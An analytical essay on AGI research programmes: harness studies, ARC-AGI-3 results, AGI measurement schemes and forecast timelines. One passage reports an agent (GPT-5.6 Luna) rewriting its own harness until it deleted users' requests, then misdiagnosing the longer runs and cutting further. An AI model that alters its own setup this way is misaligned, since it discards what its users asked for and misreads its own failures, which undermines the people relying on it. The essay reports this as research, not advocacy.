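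There is better evidence that models can absorb what a harness does. ARC Prize's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for getting a model to write out its reasoning. OpenAI later trained this behaviour into o1. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) tested this directly by training models on their output with a harness, then removing the harness. The models did about as well without it, and sometimes better. On legal questions, putting the harness back could make the results worse. The trained model had learned to compare possible charges on its own, and the harness disrupted this by supplying similar cases that pointed to an obvious but wrong charge.

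Rodionov, who works at Goertzel's organisation SingularityNET, tested one family of harnesses on three generations of OpenAI models. He had built an agent from several components without knowing which ones helped, so he compared four versions. The simplest had to keep a written description of each game. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third added regular requests to simplify that program, and the fourth added a test that replayed every past move and compared the program's predictions with what had happened. The table compares the first and fourth versions.

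| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Tested simulation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 39.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 53.7 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 65.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 74.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | 99.0 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | 98.8 | 2.8 |

Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score of the four versions by about 24 points, much more than the extra components did in any row. Adding only the simulation lowered GPT-5.5's score by 7.7 points at high effort and 2.8 at extra high, perhaps because building it distracted the agent from the game. With Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description finished every level in 41 percent fewer moves than the human baseline.

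These results support the objection, but the figures in the last column don't shrink steadily as the models improve. At extra high effort, the full set of components added more to Sol than it had to GPT-5.5. It also removed most of Sol's remaining shortfall, though it used nearly three times as much computation by Rodionov's measure. He ran each combination once and updated the harness before testing Sol, so differences of a few points aren't reliable. The experiment suggests that a strong model can do without certain instructions. More importantly, it didn't test whether the model needs a harness, because even the simplest version had files, a continuous conversation and the ability to run code.

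Other work points against the idea that models will simply absorb the systems built around them. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), agents rewrote their own harnesses, and the stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, ended up 9.23 points below its starting score. It had shortened the history it kept until it was deleting users' requests. When its runs then got longer, it attributed this to pointless repetition and shortened the history further.

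*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* distinguishes components that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, from components that organise the work, for example by limiting how much each agent has to read. The first kind tends to become unnecessary as models improve, while the second doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength. This fits Rodionov's results fairly well, but the importance of each component probably depends on the task too. In *Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 13.4 points on a test of scientific discovery when its harness lacked the controller that organised the steps. It lost about 2 points without memory and context management, which could be chance.

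The accountant's case suggests a firmer limit. However good the model is, something outside the model still has to deliver her correction and give permission to send the email.

### Models that write their own harness

If models could do the engineering themselves, the dispute between scaling and integration would change, because better models would lead directly to better harnesses, with much less need for people to design them. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether models can do this on ARC-AGI-3. Each model received a coding tool and some documentation, and wrote a complete harness for itself. It then went through two rounds of playing five public games, studying the records and revising its code. The researchers scored every version on the 20 other public games, which the models had not used for revisions.

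Across 27 attempts, the first harnesses averaged 24.5 percent on the 20 games. Two rounds of revision added 2.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 7.4, which includes zero. The gain was 8.4 points on the five games that the models had studied, so a large part of what they learned didn't carry over to other games. One revision raised a score from 29 to 54 percent by managing memory and moves better. Another cut the cost of playing by more than three quarters but halved the score from 44 to 22 percent.

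The models could have kept their existing code, but they changed it in all 54 revisions. Choosing the version that did best on the five practice games would have raised the average gain to 4.5 points, though Lehmann and Vahdati came up with that rule after seeing the results. A person running this project would probably have kept a copy of the best version without being told to.

They also tried some harnesses with a different model as the player. Weaker models still did poorly with harnesses that Sol wrote, and scores stayed near zero with harnesses that Claude Sonnet wrote, even when Sol played. A good result seems to require both a capable player and a competent harness.

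Opus 5's revised harnesses averaged 40 percent, while Tycho, which was developed with human guidance, reached 100 percent with the same model at the same effort. Tycho's developers chose its settings using all the public games, so part of that gap may come from tuning. Astra's harnesses did far better than Opus 5's, scoring between 92.6 and 97.6 percent. But Astra also had the least to gain from a harness on this benchmark, because it had already scored 99.9 percent on the harder semi-private games with the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for playing them.

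## How progress toward general intelligence is judged

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 started an argument about what such a score means. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says people may one day look back and decide that AGI arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model. ARC Prize called the result a real step forward but not proof of AGI, because the benchmark's games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. Brockman and ARC Prize agree about the score but disagree about which test a general intelligence would have to pass.

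### Tests of a finished system

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge can't tell which is which. The test is hard to prepare for because the judge can ask anything, but it rewards a machine for hiding what it is. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, writes in The Batch's *New Year Special!* (2026) that programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest that used Turing's test, had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. He adds that imitating these errors may have mattered more than intelligence.

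In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an employment test that would measure progress by the fraction of people's paid jobs a machine could do acceptably. This is much closer to what most people want from AGI, but a thousand separate programs, each written by hand for one job, would score as well as one system that had learned all thousand. Nilsson saw this problem and argued for building general systems that people could teach.

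Profit is an even looser measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, and gives the iPhone as an example.

Ng's proposal, the Turing-AGI test, combines the judge's freedom to choose questions in Turing's test with Nilsson's focus on work. The candidate gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The candidate passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

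Keeping the job secret matters most, because a company can't write rules for work it doesn't know about. One job is a small sample, though. A system that could do 70 percent of suitable jobs would pass a test on one randomly chosen job 70 percent of the time, but it would pass five in a row only about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). Ng's test would therefore need many judges and many jobs, with each job taking several days.

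Tests like these are also of little use to a team trying to measure partial progress. An agent with a good memory but no ability to plan would probably fail all of them, as would an agent with neither.

### Lists of what a mind must do

Allen Newell, one of Soar's designers, took a different approach and listed the things that any theory of the mind has to explain. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed his lists into 12 criteria in 2003:

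- behaving flexibly
- working in real time
- acting effectively towards goals
- using vast amounts of knowledge
- coping with errors and surprises
- combining different kinds of knowledge
- using language
- having a sense of self
- learning from the environment
- developing new abilities over time
- being something that evolution could produce
- being something that a brain could implement

Newell's twelve criteria were meant for theories of human cognition, so a builder of AGI can ignore the two about evolution and the brain. The other ten make a reasonable plan of work, and a team can easily see which ones it hasn't attempted.

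It is hard to decide when a system has met an item on a checklist of functions, as Laird found when he rated Soar partly on Newell's criteria. A checklist also scores each function separately, so a system could meet every item in different demonstrations and still be unable to use two of the functions on the same problem. This is a serious omission for a programme that depends entirely on connecting the parts.

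### Learning quickly from little

François Chollet objects to measuring skill at all. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, as summarized in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026). Suppose a person plays a new card game decently after five rounds, while a program needs 50,000 rounds to get good enough to beat everyone. The program has more skill, but on Chollet's definition the person has shown more intelligence.

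Measuring how efficiently a system learns gives it no credit for hand-written rules, since the programmer did the learning. But the result depends on which resources the tester counts. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not earlier training, so a model that had practised on thousands of similar games could look like a fast learner because of that experience. Each game is also scored separately, so a player could forget a game once it ended without lowering its score.

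In April 2026, when the best models scored below 1 percent, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Within five months, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 percent of levels and used 51.7 percent fewer moves on average, Live Science reports. By Chollet's standard that is progress, even allowing for the help Astra got from its harness, but he had not said that a high score would amount to AGI.

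### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of more than 30 researchers including Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, have made the most detailed attempt to quantify AGI. They define AGI as an AI that thinks at least as broadly and skillfully as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people.

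One group of researchers scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch. A total score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
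| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points within each ability come from smaller tests. In mathematics, for instance, a system gets both points for arithmetic if it answers more than 95 percent of a standard set of word problems correctly, provided it hasn't memorized them. Part of the reasoning score depends on how the system compares with people on private sets of visual pattern puzzles. It gets no points below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points above that. A system could therefore improve from the 51st percentile to the 89th without changing its total.

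The profile shows why an age, the measure Voss uses for Aigo, describes a machine poorly. An age works fairly well for children because their abilities grow more or less together. No child of any age has GPT-5's combination of full marks for calculus and none for remembering what somebody told it yesterday.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the ten abilities beforehand prevents a company from looking at its results and then quietly dropping the abilities its model lacks. But the paper also notes that covering ten areas isn't the same as coping with unfamiliar situations, which this definition, unlike Chollet's, doesn't require. The item closest to ARC-AGI-3 is a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 scored zero on it, and a perfect result would have added one point out of 100.

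The weights are also hard to defend, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. People who do well on reasoning puzzles tend to do well on other tests, but the researchers say this may not hold for AI systems. Because they don't know which of the ten abilities matter most, they weight them all equally. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead proposes a generality score that gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system with perfect cognitive abilities but no body could score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and 50 percent on this one.

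Nobody seems to have published official scores for a model newer than GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, used scores from the original table. Anyone can score a system by hand with the published tasks, but two people may well reach different totals.

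### Does a note count as a memory?

The score of zero for storing memories matters most to engineering-first programmes. It depends on a rule that the tester must open a new session, so that the system can't reread the conversation, and switch off external tools such as web search. In one example, a user mentions that he now weighs 160 pounds, not 155. After a week of other experiences, the tester asks for a calculation that depends on his weight. This test is almost the same as the accountant's correction about the school, and it belongs to a group of tests worth one point.

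A harness could pass such a test by saving a note, but Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't accept that. They call long context windows and searchable stores "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness, and they say that retrieval is no substitute for an integrated memory. They would accept a component only if it were something like a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. By that standard, many 2026 systems may still score zero. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, reviewed recent memory systems and found that they had improved a great deal but still kept memory largely outside the model.

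It seems odd to judge a memory by where it is stored. If the accountant gets the right schedule every time, she has no reason to care whether the date was in a file or in the model's weights. The researchers are presumably worried that a note only helps when somebody thinks to look it up. A tester could check for that by changing the school's closing date and then asking about its cash forecast, its audit and the best week for the accountant's holiday. An assistant that gets all of these right has learned the date in the sense that matters.

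### What an average hides

Take two invented assistants and score them from 0 to 100 on four abilities.

| | Knowledge | Language | Reasoning | Long-term memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Assistant B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A and B have the same average, but the accountant wouldn't consider them equal, because A knows more tax law than B but has to be told about the school again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 points on their own scale and still have a kind of amnesia because it lacks long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, adds that a system could earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing, and asks whether anyone could call it generally intelligent.

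The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. B still gets 75, but A gets 0 because its zero makes the whole product zero.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies the geometric mean to the published scores. Fourati argues that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas a mind is limited by its weakest essential part. With the geometric mean, GPT-5's score falls from 58 (he uses a slightly different total) to 16, but the 16 depends partly on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scores zero on memory, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one trillionth, the result would have been about 4.

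The geometric mean also exaggerates small improvements to scores near zero. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, its ordinary total would go from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would go from 0 to 54. In the invented example, giving A a memory score of 1 percent would raise its geometric mean from 0 to 32.

Fourati proposes calculating a range of means, from the ordinary average to ones that penalize low scores even more than the geometric mean does, and averaging the results. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. He finds it encouraging that these scores are close to some of the models' results on difficult reasoning tests, but percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

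Any rule that makes the total zero when one score is zero has a deeper problem. A blind person would score zero for vision, and so would have a geometric mean of zero, yet blind people plainly have general intelligence. The rule therefore makes sense only for abilities that a mind can't do without. Long-term memory is probably one of these and vision apparently isn't, but the calculation treats them the same way. Publishing the score for each ability, and saying which zeros would rule out general intelligence, is less tidy than reporting either kind of mean but more honest.

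### Working out whether a component helps

None of these scores explains *why* a system improved. For that, a team has to compare versions of the same system with and without each component. With two components, X and Y, it needs four versions: neither, X alone, Y alone, and both. If S is the score with the named components present, and S(0) is the score with neither, then

synergy = S(XY) − S(X) − S(Y) + S(0)

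The formula takes the gain from adding both components and subtracts the gain that each brings alone. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the accountant's assistant completes 40 percent of a set of jobs correctly. A memory raises this to 50, a checker that tests each schedule raises it to 45, and the two together raise it to 70. The synergy is

70 − 50 − 45 + 40 = 15

The components add 10 and 5 points separately, but 30 together. Perhaps the checker can compare a schedule with corrections only if the memory has stored them. If the pair had scored only 48, the synergy would be −7, meaning that the components interfered with each other.

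Ablations alone can overstate how much components contribute. Removing the memory from the full assistant lowers its score by 25 points, and removing the checker lowers it by 20. Those drops add up to 45 points, but the two components together added only 30. The sum counts the 15 points of synergy twice, because removing either component eliminates them.

Measuring synergy also takes many test jobs, because the result combines the errors of four measurements. If the team tested each version on a separate set of 100 jobs, the standard error of the synergy would be about 10 points, so a result of 15 might be luck. With 1,000 jobs for each version, it would be about 3 points. Giving every version the same jobs usually reduces the error too.

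A high starting score can also make two components appear to interfere with each other when they don't. If the assistant begins at 80, either component alone raises it to 95, and both together raise it to 100, the formula gives 100 − 95 − 95 + 80 = −10. The result is negative because the maximum score is 100, which leaves no room for two gains of 15. Measured by errors, the pair did slightly better than expected. Each component alone removes three quarters of the errors, so together they should have left 1.25 percent, but they left none.

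Finally, a fair comparison would give every version the same amount of computation. If the version with both components makes twice as many calls to the language model as the simpler versions, some of its gain may come from the extra computation.

### Goertzel's evaluation ecology

Goertzel plans to add mechanisms to a group of agents one at a time, and he wants comparisons of this kind for that work. A team studying three mechanisms would compare all eight versions. He rejects a single AGI score because people learn to exploit it. He instead proposes an "evaluation ecology", a profile that covers breadth, learning, transfer, calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), work alongside other agents, governability, cost and speed. He says he tried to invent simple, elegant tests and failed. With help from several language models, he came up with ten environments, including a maze, a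 robot garden, a software repository, a mathematics garden and a virtual science lab.

Some of the trials test whether a new mechanism immediately improves the decisions of frozen agents. Others compare how fast two versions learn and how much they forget when both start from the same point and have the same experiences. The distinction matters for most of the abilities this approach is supposed to provide, because a new memory might show no benefit in a frozen trial and a large one later.

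Agents may study a public set of problems, but testers decide whether to promote a mechanism based on its results on newly generated problems that agents haven't seen. The testers also keep some problem generators hidden until the code is final. After scoring, they can release much of the record as teaching material.

For each type of problem, engineers build at least two specialist programs, one with hand-written logic and one that learns, and tune them as well as they can. The problem is too easy if a random player does well, and may be impossible if a solver with access to the hidden state does badly. The specialists also serve as baselines for the general system, though Goertzel doesn't expect it to beat them every time. He would rather it recognized when to call a specialist.

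**Perfect components.** If an agent keeps getting lost in a maze, the fault could be in its map or its route planning, so the tester replaces each in turn with a perfect version. Suppose the agent normally solves 30 percent of mazes, but 80 percent with a perfect map and 35 percent with a perfect planner. The map is then the main weakness. The method can fail when both parts are bad. If each replacement alone adds only two or three points but both together raise the score to 95 percent, a tester who tried only single replacements would wrongly conclude that the fault was elsewhere, an error the tester could avoid by using the synergy formula.

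The testers would also rephrase problems to see whether the answers change, and run deliberately bad agents to make sure they score badly. An agent should score lower if it sends ten times as many messages to produce the same result, and score well if it correctly reports that the data can't distinguish between two explanations.

Goertzel is unusually specific about what wouldn't count as progress:

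- more messages, subtasks or internal activity
- one impressive demonstration, or a win on one narrow benchmark
- a higher score that came from leaked test material or from breaking the rules
- a busy module with no measurable effect on results
- a gain that vanishes when the random starting point or the presentation changes
- a better average that conceals disastrous failures or more rescue work by people

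These are good rules, and several celebrated results in AI would fail them, but the plan has weak points. Ten environments with eight measures each would produce 80 numbers. If each had a 5 percent chance of looking better by luck, a useless mechanism would appear to improve about four of them, so the team would have to decide beforehand which improvements it was looking for. Goertzel also expects the agents to build the environments and narrow solvers that will test them. Somebody else would have to build the reserved generators, because a problem isn't very well hidden from an agent that wrote the program generating it.

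When he published the plan in August 2026, it consisted mostly of documents, including a specification for the test suite and another for checking the tests. He said the team was playing with preliminary versions of the wider loop. The tests did not yet exist, and he reported no scores.

### Who has agreed to a test they could fail

The companies behind the language-model systems have gone furthest in accepting outside tests. They let ARC Prize run their models on previously unseen games, and it published scores below 1 percent. The models failed the test, but none of the companies had said that its plans depended on passing.

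LeCun's colleagues also risked a poor result when they compared their world model with rivals on real robot arms, and they reported that it failed to grasp a box three times out of four. But this tested only the world model and a simple planner. Nobody has built the six-component agent yet, so it can't be tested.

Laird assessed Soar fairly strictly against his own list of criteria, but a programme can't fail a self-assessment. Lenat's 1985 plan for Cyc included a proper test, which was whether the number of new common-sense entries per article would fall as expected, but his 2023 account with Marcus gave no result for it.

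Voss could most easily put Aigo to Ng's test, because he says it should be able to learn whatever an educated remote worker can, which is nearly what Ng's judges would ask of it. Goertzel has written the strictest rules for judging progress, but he hasn't said what result would make him abandon PRIMUS.

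## The stated timelines compared

Of the six programmes' leaders, only Goertzel and Voss have given a date for AGI itself.

| Programme | Who and when | Date given | Condition | Test of arrival | Outcome by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Lenat and colleagues, 1985 and 1987 | About a decade for the hand-written stage | Enough staff and money | Cyc learns mainly by reading | Not reached |
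| Soar | Laird, 2022 | None | None | A list of abilities that he rates himself | Large gaps remain |
| Hyperon | Goertzel, about 2007 | Ten years | "If We Really, Really Try" | Human-level AGI, no named test | Ten years passed, but he says the world didn't try |
| Hyperon | Goertzel, spring 2026 | 12 to 18 months, perhaps 36 to 48 | Staff, partners and investors | Human-level AGI, no named test | Open |
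| Hyperon | Goertzel, later in 2026 | 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | None, but he relies on Kurzweil's projection | Human-level AGI, no named test | Open |
| Aigo | Voss, about the end of 2025 | 18 to 24 months | About 50 more staff | Learns any cognitive task an educated remote worker can | No announced partner |
| LeCun's agent | LeCun, 2022 and 2026 | None for AGI; industrial uses hoped for in 2027 | None | None | No product |
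| Systems built around language models | OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028 | None | An automated AI researcher, which is narrower than AGI | Open |

Laird and LeCun have as much experience as anyone in the table, but neither gives a date. A collection of published predictions would omit them both and include Goertzel several times, making the group look more optimistic than it is.

Cyc's dates have moved more than some others. In 1990, halfway through its planned decade, Lenat and colleagues still argued that the project might conclude in another five years. In 1995, Lenat hoped for reading and machine learning within another ten years. In 2016, he told MIT Technology Review about "the doneness of Cyc", though people were still adding its knowledge by hand.

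Goertzel's recent range has been steadier. Futurism's 2024 article *Matter of Time* quotes him as finding it plausible that human-level AGI would arrive in "the next three to eight years", or 2027 to 2032. He gave the same range in 2026. This is better than a date that recedes by a year every year, but even the earliest year in the range hasn't arrived yet.

### Dates, amounts of work and conditions

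Goertzel's forecast of 2029 does not depend on funding, and it will be wrong if 2032 ends without human-level AGI. The forecast covers the whole field, but he also told Shapira that he thinks he can reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government. If he believes both, he should also expect Hyperon to reach it by 2029.

Voss estimates the effort required as a number of people multiplied by a number of months. His claim is also conditional, because it can't be shown wrong, however much time passes, until he has hired those people.

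The reliability of an effort estimate depends on the type of work. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind", which takes labour and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. They think people predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, involve a lot of creative work, but their announced release dates are often too early and seldom by a wide margin. Mathematicians, by contrast, rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous open problem. AGI is even harder to predict, because nobody can list the insights that might be missing.

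Voss's schedule assumes that only grind remains, meaning work that needs no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such a schedule only with a good argument for that assumption, and so far Voss has mostly asserted it. They also note that managers estimate a project better when they aren't directly involved in it. Voss says he has identified the tasks for the 50 new people, so he could show the list to an experienced manager outside the company and publish her estimate next to his own.

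### Making "if we really, really try" testable

Goertzel claimed that the world would have human-level AGI in ten years if it really tried. This claim is false only if the world really tried and still didn't have human-level AGI ten years later. If the world didn't try, the ten years after 2007 aren't evidence for or against it. Without other evidence, someone who gave the claim a 30 percent chance in 2007 should still have given it about 30 percent in 2017.

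Many sensible claims depend on a condition, such as a builder's estimate of six months once you have planning permission. But planning permission is a dated document, whereas nobody has defined "really trying", so after a failure a supporter can always say that the world should have tried harder or funded a different design.

A testable version would have to settle the effort, the start, the design and the test beforehand. Suppose Goertzel wrote the following, with numbers invented for the example: "If the Hyperon team has 300 engineers and $200 million a year from January 2027, then by January 2037 it will have a system that passes Ng's Turing-AGI test on four of five secret jobs." There are four possible results:

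- The team gets the money and the system passes, which is good evidence for the claim.
- The team gets the money and the system doesn't pass, so the claim is false.
- The team doesn't get the money and has no such system, so the claim is untested.
- The team doesn't get the money but builds the system anyway. The claim could still be true, but the money wasn't necessary.

The third result is the most likely one for a small programme, and nobody would learn anything from it. If the plan also set intermediate targets, including what the first $200 million should produce, a single year of funding would be enough to learn something. Voss could easily set such targets, because his schedule requires development so fast that outsiders could tell a few months after the hiring whether he was keeping to it.

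### What an overrun would do to Voss's schedule

Voss's 62 people would put in 93 to 124 person-years over 18 to 24 months. Cyc is the only one of the six programmes with both an early estimate of effort and a later total, so comparing the two helps show how much an overrun would matter.

The size of Cyc's overrun depends on which estimate and which goal are used. The final total of 2,000 person-years was ten times the 1987 estimate of 200, but only twice the 1986 estimate of 1,000 that some accounts give. If the goal was just the first million assertions, Lenat's team reached it with about half the person-years allowed, though it took about a decade.

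| Comparison taken from Cyc | Factor | Effort for Aigo, in person-years | Time with 62 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million assertions, against the 1987 estimate | 0.5 | 47 to 62 | 9 to 12 months |
| Voss's own estimate, no overrun | 1 | 93 to 124 | 18 to 24 months |
| Total effort, against the 1986 figure | 2 | 186 to 248 | 3 to 4 years |
| Total effort, against the 1987 estimate | 10 | 930 to 1,240 | 15 to 20 years |

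If all the staff started in January 2027, Voss's own estimate would put adult-level AGI in the second half of 2028. If the project needed twice the estimated effort, the date would move to 2030 or early 2031, and if it needed ten times the effort, to between 2042 and 2047.

None of these is a forecast. Cyc is a single project, and it is famous partly because it took so long. Its staff wrote facts by hand, while Voss's staff are supposed to teach a system that learns more and more by itself. Voss also starts with a working engine, which Lenat didn't have. The tenfold figure could even understate the overrun, because Cyc had used 2,000 person-years by 2023 and never reached the stage the estimate was for.

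The table still shows where the uncertainty is. Voss's range of 18 to 24 months allows for an error of about a third. The uncertainty about how much work he has failed to foresee is much larger, and hiring more people wouldn't reduce it.

### The record of earlier predictions

Armstrong and Sotala looked at many more cases. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range.

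Gaps of 50 years between predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about forecasters. They rejected the first, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They found more support for the second, that AI is always about 20 years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

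Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts predicted much the same thing, was a mistake. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that their spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. As a result, Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups, and Goertzel was among the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

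They had also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest. This finding doesn't depend on the faulty column, but it is weak evidence. The sample is small, and it leaves out nearly all the long forecasts because a prediction can only have failed if its date has passed.

When Armstrong redid the comparison with the researchers properly grouped, those trying to build AGI did expect it sooner. Among AGI researchers, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. Eight percent of the AGI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23 percent of the others'.

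AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleaned the data further by removing duplicates, survey averages and entries that weren't about general AI, and by adding some missing predictions, which left 65 in total. Among predictions made since 2000, the median year was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. The groups are small, but the 18-year gap is substantial.

The six predictions from before 1980 were unusually early, but early researchers may not all have been so optimistic. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that an early survey by Donald Michie had a median of 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys. That median is uncertain, because Michie apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50 years.

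The dates from the six programmes don't fit the joke about 20 years, either. Lenat and Goertzel first gave about ten years, Goertzel now gives about three, and Voss gives less than two from the day his staff arrive. People used to suspect forecasters of choosing dates too distant for anyone to hold them to. The conditions attached to these programmes' dates could protect forecasters in the same way, since they make it possible to give a very close date with little risk of being proved wrong.

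### Why the builders expect AGI sooner

*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) found that about 85 percent of AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher, and considered several explanations.

AGI researchers' shorter timelines may reflect greater knowledge, since people closest to the work might see progress before others do. The researchers may also be underestimating how long their own projects will take, a common tendency called the planning fallacy. Or the difference may come from selection, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers on it.

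Selection can produce a large gap even when everyone is equally well informed and nobody is biased about their own work. Suppose young researchers' guesses are spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, with a median of 2050. If only those who expect AGI before 2050 go into the field, the field's median will be 2040, ten years earlier than the whole group's.

Grace thought all three explanations fitted the data roughly equally well. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* goes a little further and concludes that AGI researchers' dates are probably too early, perhaps by as much as two decades. It argues that most of the error should be in their dates because they are a small, self-selected group, while other AI researchers are a much larger one. But it also says that greater expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation.

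AI Impacts found that dates in public statements tended to be about ten years earlier than dates in surveys of similar people. People with surprising views have more reason to announce them, and founders who need investors have even more reason.

Goertzel might reply that his 2029 date comes from Kurzweil's data and not from his own optimism, but Kurzweil's curves describe hardware. Somebody still has to judge that the software will be ready soon after, and optimism can affect that judgement. The reply would have some support, though. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong describes a later study with Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that examined five well-known predictions, including Kurzweil's, and found that models were generally better than expert judgement.

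### Outside forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent, according to Futurism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target for the company's own work.

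| Source | Date | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2028 (a target) | An automated AI researcher |
| Legg | 2028 (even odds) | AGI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general AI", one system that passes a few tests of language, mathematics and a video game |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | A "general AI system" that passes a long Turing test and other exams, and can assemble a model car |
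| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2047 or 2050 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

Much of the spread comes from the last column. Voss's system would count as AGI as soon as it could *learn* an educated remote worker's tasks. To meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it would have to outperform most professionals at nearly every desk job, which could take years of further learning. The stronger Metaculus question also requires control of a robot, which Voss doesn't promise. It would therefore be consistent to expect Voss's kind of AGI in 2030 and the institute's in 2050.

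The institute's experts give a median estimate of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050, but only on the condition that it arrives this century. Their median estimate for that condition is 80 percent, so together the medians imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. However, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

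Goertzel's forecast of 2029 is about two decades earlier than the experts' median. This gap is close to the old one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, though the similarity could be a coincidence because the definitions differ. But his date is only about three years earlier than the forecast for the stronger Metaculus question, so it is no longer as unusual as it was in 2007.

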